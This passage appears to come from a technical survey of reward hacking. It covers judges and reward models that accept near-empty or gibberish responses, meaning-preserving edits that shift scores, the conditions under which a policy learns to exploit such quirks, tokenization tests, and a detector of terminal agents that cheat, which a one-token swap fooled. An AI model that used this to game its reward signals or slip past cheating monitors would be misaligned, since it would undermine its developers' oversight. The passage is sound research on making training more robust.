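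Newer judges vary in how often they accept near-empty responses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 strings on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single symbol on 84.7 percent of the problems, but no other string on more than 3.2 percent. Qwen3.8-27B accepted an opening phrase on 1.5 percent of the problems and almost nothing else.

Reward models that output a score have similar weaknesses, as the high-scoring strings in the previous section showed. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce non-linguistic text. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2, scored this text above GPT-5's answers in at least 97.6 percent of cases.

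### Edits that preserve the meaning

Ordinary responses can also gain or lose reward for reasons unrelated to their quality. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edits to RewardBench that should not change which response is better, and measured how often ten leading reward models still ranked the pairs correctly. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two Skywork models before and after some of these edits.

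| Edit | Based on Llama 3.1 8B | Based on Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91 to 92 | 79 to 77 |
| Spaces around every punctuation mark | 92 to 91 | 85 to 82 |
| Python code compressed | 93 to 91 | 80 to 62 |
| A letter missing in 30 percent of words | 91 to 88 | 83 to 72 |
| Paraphrase | 91 to 75 | 83 to 68 |
| Answer formats swapped | 95 to 73 | 91 to 71 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes | 90 to 59 | 83 to 63 |

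Added spaces change the tokens next to every punctuation mark, but they lower each of the ten models' scores by only about 1 or 2 points. Compressing code removes whitespace but also renames variables, so the Gemma-based model's 18-point drop isn't necessarily due to whitespace.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Llama-based model lost 23 points, so it must have relied partly on the format.

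Ranking accuracy can hide large changes in the scores, because most of the edits apply to both responses and equal shifts cancel. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores drastically but barely affected the rankings. Editing only one response could therefore do more harm than the table suggests.

Their remedy is to train the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the human rating of response y, and ỹ is a paraphrase written by Llama 3 70B, the loss is

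(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term is ordinary regression to the rating. The second, weighted by α = 10, penalizes any difference between the two scores. The table shows accuracy on the original and the edited pairs.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 to 78.3 | 90.5 to 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 to 54.1 | 66.4 to 57.7 |
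| Safety | 84.6 to 75.3 | 78.9 to 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 to 65.9 | 84.9 to 69.1 |

The extra term reduced the losses from all edits combined, even though the training used only paraphrases. But it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category, and on the edited pairs in the safety category. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training data helped less. When the researchers sampled 64 responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a Llama 3 70B judge preferred the responses selected by the more robust model's scores in up to 59 percent of comparisons.

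### From a scoring quirk to learned behavior

A policy learns to exploit a string that a reward model wrongly scores highly only if it sometimes produces that string, the string gets a higher reward than a real attempt at the task, and the gain exceeds the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The reward and the penalty can be compared directly. Suppose training can only shift the policy between honest attempts, with an average reward of b, and one near-empty string, with an average reward of a. If the reference model produces the string with probability p, the best policy produces it with probability w, where

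w / (1 − w) = p / (1 − p) · exp((a − b)/β).

Suppose a string has a reference probability of one in a million and an average reward of 0.9, against 0.5 for honest attempts. Always producing it would gain 0.4 in reward and incur a penalty of β · log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, and the best policy uses the string in only 0.005 percent of its responses. With β = 0.01, the penalty falls to 0.14, and the best policy uses the string practically every time. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.01 in the run that collapsed, but they also normalized the rewards, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

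Training can't reward a string that the policy never samples, even if the best policy would use it. The collapsed run sampled about 120,000 responses, so a string with a probability of one in a million would probably never have appeared. Chance can therefore decide whether a run collapses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs.

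Lyu and colleagues tested the role of sampling by changing how often the policy produced each of their 14 types of string. The original 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced strings of these types in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to a short fine-tuning stage, with each type making up 0.3 to 4 percent of the examples. They then trained the policy against seven judges. They defined exposure as the rate at which the policy produced a string multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the type with the highest exposure. That type also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12.

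Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each response with others to the same prompt, so it reinforces an accepted string more strongly when most genuine attempts fail. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so training reinforced an accepted string about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard ones.

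Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which a string's effect depends on its reward relative to other answers. In an arithmetic task, a checker that accepted any response containing a certain keyword reduced the share of problems solved from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, presumably because honest answers earned more reward.

Lyu and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so their experiment doesn't test the last condition. It does suggest measuring, before training, how often the policy produces a suspect string and how often the judge accepts it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug (2026)* proposes finding such strings by running the judge and a stricter checker on the same responses and looking for those that only the judge accepts.

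DPO has no separate scorer during training, so the policy can't search for strings that score well. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, and a near-empty response can benefit from a scoring quirk only if it is already in the data as a chosen response. This can happen if developers use a faulty judge to label the pairs. If they repeatedly sample new responses, have the judge label them and run DPO again, the search resumes, but more slowly. DPO can still make responses outside the data more probable, as the squeezing effect shows, but not because a scorer has rewarded them. These conclusions follow from how the two training methods work, and none of the experiments above used DPO.

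The shortcuts that policies learn are often ordinary phrases. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning (2026)* used GPT-4o to check for repeated tokens, odd punctuation and nonsense in the outputs of models after preference learning. The Llama models rarely produced these, but they did use formulaic openings and closings. The smallest Qwen model began nearly every response with the same word.

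### Content or tokens

Scoring the same text under different tokenizations, as suggested for "Freedom" in the previous section, can also show whether a judge's quirk is a tokenization artifact. The quirk depends on the tokens if the judge stops accepting the response when it is split differently, and on the content if the judge still accepts it. As a control, correct and plainly wrong answers should be split just as unusually, because the judge might be stricter with any text split that way. A lone punctuation mark usually has only one possible token, so the test would have to vary the tokens around it.

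No published study appears to have run this test on a reward model or a judge. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages (2026)* applies the design to language models, comparing the canonical tokenization with random and single-character ones. *Broken Tokens?* found that instruction-tuned models still respond fluently to unusual splits, while base models treat the splits as misspellings and imitate them until the output becomes nonsense. A judge built on an instruction-tuned model may therefore also handle unusual splits.

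Indirect evidence suggests that the fault in the largest Qwen2.5 judge concerns content rather than particular tokens. On GSM8K it accepted each of the ten strings at least 77 percent of the time, although they are in several languages and share few tokens. When the question was left out, it accepted none of the same strings.

General-Verifier was far more selective. On MATH it accepted a blank space 66.8 percent of the time and a full stop only 1.3 percent. In its prompt, the response sits between a space and two line breaks, so the tokenizer may merge a blank response with the surrounding whitespace. The model might then receive an unusual whitespace token, which would make the high acceptance rate for blank spaces a tokenization artifact. Qwen3.6's acceptance of a single symbol may be one too, but selectivity alone doesn't prove that tokenization is the cause.

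The look-alike letters in reWordBench are harder to classify because they change both the characters and the tokens, though a reader sees the same words. Splitting the original text into single-character tokens would help separate these effects. If accuracy fell as far as it did with the look-alikes, the loss of familiar tokens could explain the result. If it stayed high, the foreign characters would be the more likely cause. Developers could also replace the paraphrase in Wu and colleagues' loss with the same text tokenized differently, which nobody appears to have tried.

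By contrast, the model in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) depends little on the formatting of its input. It is a small network trained to detect when an agent working in a computer terminal has cheated on its task. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random cheating run above a random honest one, was 0.9467. The input contains markers that separate the steps and label each one as a command or an observation. The table shows the effect of changing the input after training.

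| Change to the input | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9467 |
| Separators removed | 0.9468 |
| Labels shuffled | 0.9455 |
| All markers removed | 0.9433 |
| Every step labeled as an observation | 0.9414 |
| The agent's written reasoning removed | 0.6213 |

The detector relies on the agent's words and hardly at all on the markers. The figure without the reasoning is low partly because the detector was trained with that text, since a new detector trained without it reached 0.7631. Removing markers changes the input text, so this ablation doesn't replace the test with different tokenizations. The detector is also sensitive to some small changes. Swapping one token in a sequence the researchers had constructed to look honest raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.003 to 0.877.
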